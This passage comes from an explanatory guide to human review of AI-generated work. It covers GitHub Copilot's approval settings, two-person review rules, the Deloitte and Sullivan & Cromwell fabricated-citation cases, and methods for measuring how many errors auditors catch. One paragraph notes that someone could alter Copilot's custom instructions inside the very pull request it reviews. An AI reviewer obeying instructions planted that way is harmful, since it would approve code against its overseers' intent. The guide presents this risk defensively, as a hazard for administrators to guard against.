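Soylent's software enforced the separation, so nobody had to remember it. GitHub, a website where programmers store and review shared code, enforces a similar rule for its AI system, Copilot. When someone gives Copilot a task, it writes the code, opens a pull request and asks that person to review it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, that person's approval doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve the code before it becomes part of the program.

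On GitHub, an auditor can also report a problem without triggering a repair. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*, Copilot now changes its code only when someone with permission to change the project addresses it by name in a comment. GitHub's review guide doesn't specify whether an auditor's approval still counts if the auditor orders a repair, so a team needs its own rule.

Since September 2026, Copilot has also been able to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the code is ready, but this opinion alone doesn't count as an approval. Administrators can turn on a setting that lets Copilot submit approvals that do count. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and an approval lapses when somebody adds new changes.

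GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but Copilot can supply the required approval. A prompter who opens a pull request for AI-generated code under their own name can therefore satisfy a one-approval rule without a second person.

When Copilot opens the pull request, the prompter's approval doesn't count, and GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve code it wrote. The table shows how many people are needed besides the prompter if Copilot's approvals are enabled and count as one approval.

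| Who opened the pull request | One approval required | Two approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| The prompter | 0 | 1 |
| Copilot, if it may approve its own code | 0 | 1 |
| Copilot, if it may not | 1 | 2 |

A team that wants both Copilot's approval and a second person's should therefore require two approvals. If it can manage only one approval, it should leave Copilot's approvals off for any code that matters.

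Two other features make Copilot's approval weaker than it may look. First, GitHub offers a "Fix with Copilot" button beside each of Copilot's review comments. With approvals on, Copilot could find a problem, fix it and then approve the result, so one developer's AI system would do all three stages of Find-Fix-Verify. Second, Copilot takes its custom instructions from the changed version of the project, so someone could alter those instructions in the same pull request Copilot is reviewing. Administrators can reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

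### Rules that require two people

Other organisations openly assign one of the two roles to an AI system. karectl's *ADR-0010 — Two-Person Review Rule* (2025) sets out a procedure for releasing results from a secure research environment. An AI agent always does the first review and a person does the second. The researcher who submitted the results can't review them. If the agent asks for changes or escalates the request, the person has to do a full review.

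If the agent approves, the person may accept its findings without examining each item. The record then includes a marker showing that the person made no independent check. The marker is a good idea because it lets later readers tell an AI review with a human signature from two real reviews. But a request can still pass the two-person rule without any person having examined the results in detail.

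The written rules also contradict themselves. They require the human reviewer to hold a checker's role on the project, but bar every project member from reviewing. The sample code rejects anyone with a role on the project, which would include the checkers. An organisation that builds such a rule into software should test that it admits the right people as well as keeping out the wrong ones.

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule, and an AI reviewer can't count as either person. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a fingerprint lock.

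The requirement for two people doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match may do the most harm in these fields. Under the original Act, the requirement would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone subject to the rule should confirm the date in the current text.

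The wording of Article 14(5) is useful even though the article does not apply to a market brief. A firm whose policy requires "two reviewers" may end up with one person and an AI system, or with two people looking at the screen together. It can exclude both by requiring "two people, separately" instead.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system of rules and software that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked about academic works in the footnotes that didn't seem to exist.

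Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released in *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Shortly before issuing the report, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations from a list of sources.

An AI system asked to complete a citation may fill in whatever details are missing, and a reader can't tell from the footnote which ones it supplied. A manager sorting work by risk might still have put both tasks in the bottom tier.

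Deloitte wrote in September that a review before publication had corrected some errors but had not identified them all. It didn't name the reviewers, who may also have written the prompts. In an apology to the department six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are compatible if someone looked over the output but skipped part of what Deloitte's policies required. They don't establish that anyone at Deloitte other than the prompter checked the citations.

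The client's staff looked at the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) includes a list of 12 formatting problems that an official sent Deloitte three days before delivery. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently tested the links, but the citations of the invented books had none.

In a later check, the department looked for each source and recorded where it could be found. It marked 13 of the first 45 entries as needing review. Staff couldn't find some of these works, and other entries had the wrong date, committee or author's name. This check took more work than clicking on links, but it showed whether staff could find each source and whether its details were correct.

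Even searching for each title would have missed some of the errors. The report attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that, according to the journalist, had no such paragraphs. It also cited a real scholar's article under the wrong title to support a point about software design. The journalist's enquiry, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), describes the article as an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. An auditor has to read the sources to catch errors like these.

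Deloitte repaired the report through a further review under its chief risk officer. On 26 September it sent the department a new version with corrected citations, a revised case summary and changes to grammar and structure, along with marked-up copies. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That version wasn't final, despite the senior oversight. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another corrected version on 3 February 2026. The department doesn't specify what changed, so the new corrections may have been minor.

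Deloitte and its client also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the client department's deputy secretary, replied that Deloitte had not attributed the errors to generative AI when it apologised. She also asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. A list of the AI tools used, attached to the original report, would have prevented the argument.

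Both the firm and an individual faced consequences. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee and that the partner responsible was leaving. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that the government was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier.

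### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed that some of the citations were wrong. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, wrote to the judge to apologise.

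Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. The motion gave the wrong volume, page and year for one cited case. The firm then rechecked its other documents in the matter and listed corrections to another 21 paragraphs, whose errors it believed had nothing to do with AI.

Dietderich describes two safeguards that failed. The firm's AI policy requires lawyers to independently check everything they get from an AI system, but whoever prepared the motion didn't follow it. The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations, but this review missed both the AI errors and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human.

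Insurance Journal (2026) calls this a "secondary review process", which suggests a second reader. Dietderich doesn't use the phrase or say who reviewed the citations, whether they knew about the AI system, or whether they opened the cases. The letter is therefore good evidence that a review failed, but weaker evidence that an independent second person did the review.

The reviewers missed human errors as well as fabrications, so the difficulty of spotting AI errors doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Looking up a case also exposes a wrong page number, whoever typed it. Most likely, nobody looked up many of these citations, or somebody did so too quickly.

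Both firms had trained the people using AI. Deloitte's training covered the importance of comparing all output with its sources, and Sullivan & Cromwell told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Errors still got through, and outsiders who knew the subject or had a reason to look found them. Neither firm has published anything showing whether a particular colleague was assigned to open each source, had enough time to do it, and reported having done it.

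### Who answers for an escaped error

Lawyers have the most developed rules on this question. A US lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal claims have support. Will calls this duty nondelegable, meaning the lawyer can ask someone else to do the checking but remains responsible for the result. Relying on a paralegal is not a defence, and relying on an AI program is an even weaker excuse.

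Supervisors also have duties under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form. They must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and assistants under them meet professional standards. Using AI doesn't remove that duty, and knowing little about AI is no excuse for neglecting it. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a junior lawyer filed an unverified AI-generated argument, and the supervising lawyer told the court that they didn't know how to use AI. The junior, the supervisor and their firm had all breached the duty of competence.

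*Leiske v. Kidd* is unusually close to paired review. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Richard Rollo, the lawyer who signed the brief, had used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments. Rollo then gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and filed the brief without rechecking it. These two auditors may have hesitated to send the work back because Rollo was a senior colleague who also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

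Rollo first blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, but later accepted full responsibility and had to pay $2,500. Delaware's rules normally hold a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its partners, but Will excused the firm because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

Other courts have divided the consequences differently. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, only the two firms had to pay, not any individual. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a case in which three lawyers broke the rules of conduct over AI-generated citations, but the judge fined only two. The third said the filing had arrived at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. An auditor who receives a draft too late to check it may get some sympathy,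 but refusing to sign would be safer.

Inside an organisation, it makes sense to hold people responsible for what they controlled. The prompter is responsible for stating the intent, disclosing the use of AI and making the repairs. The auditor is responsible for having done the checks they report. The person who approves the work is responsible for the decision to use it. This division doesn't limit what a client or a court can demand of the organisation or the signatory.

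Not every missed error is misconduct. An auditor with a 75% catch rate misses a quarter of the errors while doing the job properly. If a manager punishes each miss, auditors have a reason to reject harmless drafts or avoid auditing. However, an auditor who reports checking nine figures after looking up only three has misreported the work.

### Whether sign-off only shifts the blame

Critics of sign-off argue that it changes who gets the blame without reducing the number of errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A director who has five minutes to approve a forty-page AI draft is in much the same position.

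*Leiske* partly supports this argument. The firm's policy and training helped it avoid a penalty, although they hadn't kept false law out of the brief. If a policy is enough to protect a firm, the firm has less reason to pay for the hours that real checking takes. There is also little evidence that responsibility alone makes people more careful. In the flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, trying to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

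Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, makes a related complaint about risk registers, the lists organisations keep of their risks and how they control them. An entry that reads "human review" shows only that a person was involved. Hopkins would want to know what the reviewer could see, how they could verify it, and whether their approval applied to the version the organisation finally used.

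Without a named approver, a check can be missed. In *Lacey*, several lawyers were involved and none of them checked the citations. If one of them had needed to sign a statement that the check was complete, that lawyer would have had a reason to ask who had done it. A named approver can also refuse a draft, insist on more time and answer questions afterwards. Within two days of learning about the errors, Dietderich had apologised to the court and to the other firm, and Sullivan & Cromwell had rechecked its other filings.

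This last benefit comes after the error has got through review, so it only partly answers the critics. Their argument is strongest where the approver had no real chance to find the error or stop the work. An organisation can address much of this objection by giving the approver the sources, enough time and the power to refuse, and by treating a refusal as a normal part of the job. If it won't do that, recording that nobody checked the work would be more honest than collecting a signature.

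### What a sign-off record should contain

Will's order in *Leiske* is a useful guide to what people want to know after an error gets past review. The judge asked who had entered the prompts, how the output had got into the brief, and what instructions the paralegal had been given. He also asked which tools were used to verify citations, whether any attorney had verified the cited text, whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version, and what Rollo had done between learning about the errors and filing the correction. Someone who writes this down at the time can answer in minutes instead of relying on memory months later.

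Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that a statement such as "AI was used" is often true but uninformative. Xexéo proposes stating, for each document, section or paragraph, how AI contributed and how a person evaluated the result. A fuller version adds the purpose, the degree of human control, and whether prompts and earlier drafts can be traced. Xexéo demonstrates the proposal only on the article itself. Recording all this for every paragraph of a one-page brief would take longer than the audit. For most work, it seems enough to name the parts that AI wrote and keep the prompts.

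The record for the market brief could fit on one page:

| | |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4, saved as a PDF, with its digital fingerprint (a code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters it). |
| Intent | To show the client which of the three companies is in the best shape. On Wednesday the client confirmed that the June quarter is the right period. |
| Use of AI | The name and version of the AI system. It drafted all nine figures and all the text except the last paragraph, and redrafted the ranking after the audit. The prompts are on file. |
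| Prompter | Name. Wrote the prompts and made the repairs. |
| Auditor | Name. Looked up all nine figures in the filings and assessed the reasoning before seeing any AI review. |
| Findings and repairs | Company C's margin: changed from 14.2% to 12.0%, and the ranking revised. Company A's growth: new stores now described as a small part of it. Company B's loan: sentence added. Company C's December sales: note added. |
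| Check of the repairs | On Thursday morning the auditor compared every changed sentence in version 4 with the filings, and reread the recommendation. |
| Not checked | Whether other companies in the industry have similar debts. |
| Approval | Name, date and time. Approved version 4 for this client only. |

In a small team, the auditor can also approve the work, as long as someone else made the repairs. If an AI reviewer took part, the record should show whether the auditor checked its findings or accepted them without checking, as karectl's record does.

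The approval applies only to version 4. If the prompter improves the wording of the recommendation on Thursday afternoon, the brief becomes version 5, and the auditor has to check the new sentence before anyone sends it.

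## Testing whether the audit catches errors

The sign-off record for the market brief lists the errors the auditor found but doesn't show how many the auditor missed. A firm can estimate that number by planting errors, comparing two people's lists of errors, or rechecking approved work later.

### Approvals, edits and review times

The Share of drafts that auditors send back is the easiest figure to collect, but it is almost useless on its own. If an auditor returns 5 drafts out of 100, each for a real error, those may be the only bad drafts, or there may be 50 bad drafts, of which the auditor missed 45. The share returned is *q* × *s*, the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so a low figure can result from either good drafts or careless checking.

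Signatures have the same weakness. In *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, a blog post for a company that sells AI software for medical documents, Soares (2026) makes the same complaint about approvals and timestamps that Hopkins makes about risk registers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes an appeal over nonexistent cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court had caught. The court had relied on them in its order.

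Counting changes is not much better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos, then showed them an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The raters changed their ratings 17% of the time when the AI system was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong. Many had noticed the wrong ratings, since they reported agreeing with them much less, but this would barely have shown in a log of changes.

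Long review times can also be misleading. In Atlassian's experiment, people spent more time on the polished proposal but flagged fewer of its flaws. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks from an AI tool, and 25 seconds on those with none. An auditor may likewise spend longer on a draft just because a tool has left more comments on it.

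### Measuring a catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is one planted on purpose, so the firm knows it is there. If an auditor finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. If the auditor's true rate were 46%, the chance of finding 14 or more would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of finding 14 or fewer if the true rate were 88%. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 79%.

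The result also helps estimate how many real errors remain. If the auditor found 7 real errors in the same drafts and catches real errors at the same 70% rate, the drafts contained about 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10, so about 3 remain. Since the catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, the number remaining could be from about 1 to 8.

The test should count false alarms too, because an auditor who objects to everything will find every planted error. Raters in the study by Dong and colleagues caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 10 of every 100 ratings were wrong, raters would catch 4.4 errors and raise 9 false alarms, so two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

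### Choosing the errors

Planted errors can be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models found nearly everything. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. With the revised set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were deletions.

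*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that people find omissions hard to spot. A test without omissions will therefore probably overstate how well the auditor catches errors.

Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings, each by at least two points on a five-point scale, with no more than three per video. They then excluded 8 from the count, because experts disagreed about the right answer or because nobody could have found the error from the video alone. Raters caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A firm running a similar test could therefore raise or lower its catch rate by choosing the size of the errors.

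The best source of realistic errors is the firm's own records. For the market brief, the planted errors could include a six-month revenue figure, an adjusted margin, a wrong explanation of growth and a deleted sentence about a loan. Records of past audits contain only errors the auditors caught, so it's worth adding any that clients or later checks found. Whoever plants an error also has to change everything that depends on it. If the draft lists a new margin for Company C but keeps the old ranking, the auditor may notice the contradiction without opening the filing.

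Even then, the seeded errors may not resemble those still in the work. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many types, and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. A firm should report a separate catch rate for each type, because an overall rate of 70% could mean that auditors caught nearly every wrong figure but almost no omissions.

**How many to plant.** Twenty errors in one brief would give the test away. Even one in every third draft may be too many. People are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, so the auditor could catch a larger share in the test than in ordinary work. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, says that people reading scans miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer, and puts its prevalence in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. One planted error in every ten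 drafts is more realistic, but planting 20 would then take 200 drafts.

### Keeping seeded errors out of finished work

A firm that plants errors has to make sure no client receives one. Wrong versions sometimes go out by accident, as in the Florida appeal where the court received the uncorrected draft.

The safest material is work that the firm has already delivered, or an invented case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, tested trainee doctors this way, with incorrect AI readings and no patient at risk. An auditor may recognise last year's quarter and guess that it's a test, though. If the firm wants to test live work, it can follow these steps:

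1. A coordinator who is neither the prompter nor the auditor saves the clean draft, plants the error in a copy and records exactly what changed.
2. The auditor checks the copy and submits the findings.
3. The coordinator tells the auditor about the seed before anyone starts repairs, and removes it from the findings.
4. The prompter repairs the clean draft, using only the real findings.
5. Before sign-off, the coordinator searches the final version for the planted text.

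The extra steps take time and could delay a client, so it makes sense to limit live tests to routine work with a distant deadline.

### Treating the auditors fairly

Auditors should know that the firm plants errors in some drafts, but not which ones. Dong and colleagues told their raters that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but not that anyone had planted errors. That may be acceptable in a paid experiment that ends after two rounds, but a colleague who discovers a secret test at work has good reason to distrust the next handoff note.

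Small tests can't reliably rank auditors. An auditor who finds 17 of 20 errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%, which overlaps widely with the interval for one who finds 14. Rewarding the first and warning the second would mostly reflect luck. The firm can pool the results to judge the procedure, and privately show each auditor the errors they missed. It should give auditors their usual time and sources during tests and count that time as work.

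### Clinicians shown wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have done the most to test how people respond to known AI errors. Their participants made diagnoses with AI advice rather than auditing finished drafts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well an auditor would catch errors in a filing.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly.

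| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Their results were compared with readings where the suggestion was correct, not with unaided readings, so the gap may partly reflect correct suggestions helping readers as well as incorrect ones misleading them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make.

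Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did measure unaided performance in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool had really got wrong, among them 14 cancers it had missed. The median reader's detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. This is the omission problem again, since the tool had left the cancers unmarked. Where the tool had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared more cases with it (39%) than without it (21%). All the readers worked unaided first, so the order may have had some effect.

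A third mammography experiment also varied when readers saw the AI system's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers in Milan changed 30% of the system's suggestions by one category, which kept them plausible, and didn't tell the six radiologists. Readers followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 33.9% when they had already made their own assessment. An auditor who writes down findings before opening an AI review can therefore still be misled by it, and has to check the source wherever the two differ.

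Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI system cut both rates to about 17% or 18%. But the readers always saw the heatmaps last, on their third assessment of the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The closest of these studies to generative AI at work is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

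Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases with sound recommendations, so if all the harm came from the flawed ones, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that the training wasn't enough, but as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

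*Risk Estimates* counted a trainee's answer as automation bias only when it matched the AI system's wrong answer. A firm can sort its auditors' mistakes the same way. If they repeat an AI reviewer's mistakes, the firm should change how auditors use the tool. Other mistakes point to a lack of time or knowledge.

### Estimating the remaining errors from two lists

Seeding takes preparation, but a firm can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any if two people check the same draft separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Let *E* be the unknown total. The first checker found 20 of the *E* errors, and 10 of the 15 that the second checker found. If the checks are independent, the first checker should have found about the same share of both groups:

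20 ÷ *E* = 10 ÷ 15

so *E* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two have seen 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves about 5.

In general, if the lists contain *A* and *B* errors and *C* appear on both, the total is about *AB*/*C*. The number that both checkers missed is about

(*A* − *C*) × (*B* − *C*) ÷ *C*

Plus Magazine explains how to estimate the number of errors that both people missed. The number that only the first person found is multiplied by the number that only the second found, then divided by the number they both found. If two people find plenty of errors but few of the same ones, many more are probably left.

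Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* credits the method to "Probabilities in Proofreading", a 1976 paper by the mathematician George Pólya. Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) calls the method a conjuring trick and builds a mathematical model to estimate how well it performs.

The method depends on the two reviewers finding errors independently. The table applies the formula to four pairs where the true number of remaining errors is known. The first three pairs were invented for earlier examples, in which the draft has 20 errors, and their figures are averages. The fourth is the pair of AI models that reviewed work with 150 planted errors in Song's follow-up study.

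| Pair | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated left | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each catching 60% | 12 | 12 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Ten easy errors, ten hard ones | 12 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| One good at reasoning, one at figures | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56 | 64 | 35 | 17.4 | 65 |

When both checkers find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap a lot and the draft looks nearly clean. In Song's data, the formula would have predicted about 17 remaining errors when there were 65. Errors that neither checker could ever find don't appear in *A*, *B* or *C*, so a draft could contain any number of them without changing the estimate. The seven deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test were errors of this kind.

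The estimate can also be too high when the two people have different skills, as in the third row. Calculating it separately for each type of error fixes this. The reasoning specialist finds 2 of the 10 wrong figures on average, the accountant finds 8, and both find 1.6, which gives the correct total of 10. This also works for easy and hard errors, if somebody can tell them apart.

Repeated checks leave more errors than the average catch rate suggests, because the easy errors are caught first and the errors left for each later pass are harder to find. *Hazards of optimal proofreading*, a 1983 letter by a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the number of errors left after several passes with the number expected if every error were equally easy to catch. In its examples with an average catch rate of 75%, the number left is 1.2 to 1.4 times the expected number after two passes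 and 2.9 to 4.2 times after four. With an average of 90%, it is 11 to 22 times the expected number after four passes.

There are practical traps too:

- **The same draft.** Both people have to check the same version. If the prompter repairs errors before the handoff, the auditor can't find them and the overlap disappears.
- **False alarms.** Someone has to remove these first. Five on the first list would make it 25 long and raise the estimated total from 30 to 37.5.
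- **Small numbers.** In the original example, 12 shared errors instead of 10 would leave about 2 undiscovered, and 8 would leave 10 or 11. With no shared errors at all, the formula gives no answer.

The method suits a long report better than a one-page brief. If it suggests that five errors remain, the draft needs another check. Its result is best read as a minimum, because even when it suggests that no errors remain, there may be some that neither person can see.

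### Re-auditing approved work

The most direct way to measure how many errors the audit misses is to recheck a random sample of approved work. Someone who had no part in the original audit and hasn't seen its findings should do the second check, and take longer over it. Client complaints aren't a substitute, because many errors never reach anyone who would recognise them.

If the re-audit finds errors in 3 of 100 approved briefs, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The re-auditor also misses errors. If they catch 70% of them, a measured 3% suggests a true rate of about 4.3%. The true rate is probably higher still, because errors that one careful person has already missed tend to be hard to spot.

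A firm with risk tiers should sample each tier separately, then weight the results. Suppose it approves 200 high-risk drafts and 800 low-risk ones, and re-audits 40 of each. If 2 of the high-risk sample and 1 of the low-risk sample contain errors, the rates are 5% and 2.5%, and the overall rate is (200 × 5% + 800 × 2.5%) ÷ 1,000 = 3%. Dividing 3 by 80 would overstate the rate at 3.75%, because high-risk drafts make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the approved drafts.

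*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways for AI companies to track how much of their research AI does, suggests recording whether a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with that review, what the defect was, and whether it was found during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. The record should also include each defect's severity. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot in 2024, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A firm copying this method should choose the drafts at random, because people may otherwise pick ones that already look odd.

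Some of the errors will be in work that a client has already used. The firm should decide before the first re-audit who will tell the client, or people will be tempted not to look very hard.

### When a firm can drop the second person

Whether the auditor is still needed has to be judged from the prompter's drafts before the auditor corrects them. A run of clean approved drafts shows that the prompter and auditor do well together, which isn't a reason to remove either of them.

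The rule for ending full checks of the nine figures applies here too. The number of randomly chosen drafts that must be clean in a row is about 3 divided by the error rate the firm will tolerate, or 300 drafts for a 1% rate. If a share *p* of drafts contain an error, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at a 1% error rate a clean run of 300 has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The rate to tolerate depends on how much harm an escaped error does. If the firm wants to allow one bad draft in the run, it needs about 475 drafts for a 1% rate, and it has to choose that plan before it starts.

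A draft is "clean" here only if it contains no errors, and an auditor can miss some. If the auditor catches only 70% of errors, 300 drafts without a finding rule out only error rates above about 1.4%, and the firm needs roughly 430 to rule out rates above 1%. The seeded test should therefore come first. Otherwise, a firm with a careless auditor would soon collect 300 approvals and wrongly conclude that it didn't need auditors.

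One misread column can spoil several of the nine figures in a brief at once, so the 306 figures in 34 briefs aren't 306 separate trials. Counting them that way would make the test seem much quicker than it is.

The firm needs a new test run whenever the model, task, prompts or sources change. The model may change without notice because, as Litvak points out, several model names carry no date and providers update the models behind them. A team that produces five briefs a week would need more than a year to collect 300, and would probably be using a different model by the end. A 1% standard is impractical for that team, so it should keep the auditor for important work and accept a looser standard for the rest.

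After dropping the second person, the firm should still audit a random share of drafts, because the prompter may check less carefully or more carefully when working alone. If the error rate rises to 5% and the firm audits 20 drafts a month with a 70% catch rate, it has about an even chance of finding a bad draft in the first month and about a three-in-four chance within two months.

Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which tested a way to reduce human checks in breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to the standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI, which cut the radiologists' workload by 44%. The researchers then counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds, after a woman had been told her scan was clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, but the data are compatible with anything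 from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase with AI support. Some of these cancers had probably grown since the scan, so not all were misses, but that applies to both groups. Even a trial this large couldn't rule out a small increase, so a firm with a few hundred drafts can't expect to detect a small increase in missed errors.

### Which result should change what

An escaped error could have come from any stage of the work, so the firm should trace it before changing anything. If it wasn't in the draft the auditor received, someone introduced it during repair. If it was in the auditor's findings, the repair failed or the wrong version went out. The audit missed the error only if it was in the draft but not in the findings.

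| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Auditors miss seeds of every kind | Give them more time, or choose people who know the subject better. |
| They find wrong figures but miss omissions | Have them list what the work should cover before they read it. |
| They raise many false alarms | Put more of the intent and the prompter's earlier decisions in the handoff note. |
| Their mistakes match the AI reviewer's | Show them its comments later, and require a source for every point they accept. |
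| Two checkers find the same errors and miss the same seeds | Replace one with someone who has different skills, or have one check by another method. |
| Seeded catch rate is high, but re-audits find missed errors | Plant harder errors, modelled on the ones that escaped. |
| Errors turn up in approved low-risk work | Reconsider which work belongs in that tier. |
| A long run of drafts is clean before the audit, and the catch rate is high | Drop the second person for that task, and keep sampling. |

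It's best to make one change at a time and repeat the test with new seeds, since auditors will remember the old ones. With 20 seeds in each test, a rise from 14 to 17 seeds found could easily be due to chance, so the firm should pool several rounds before deciding a change has worked.
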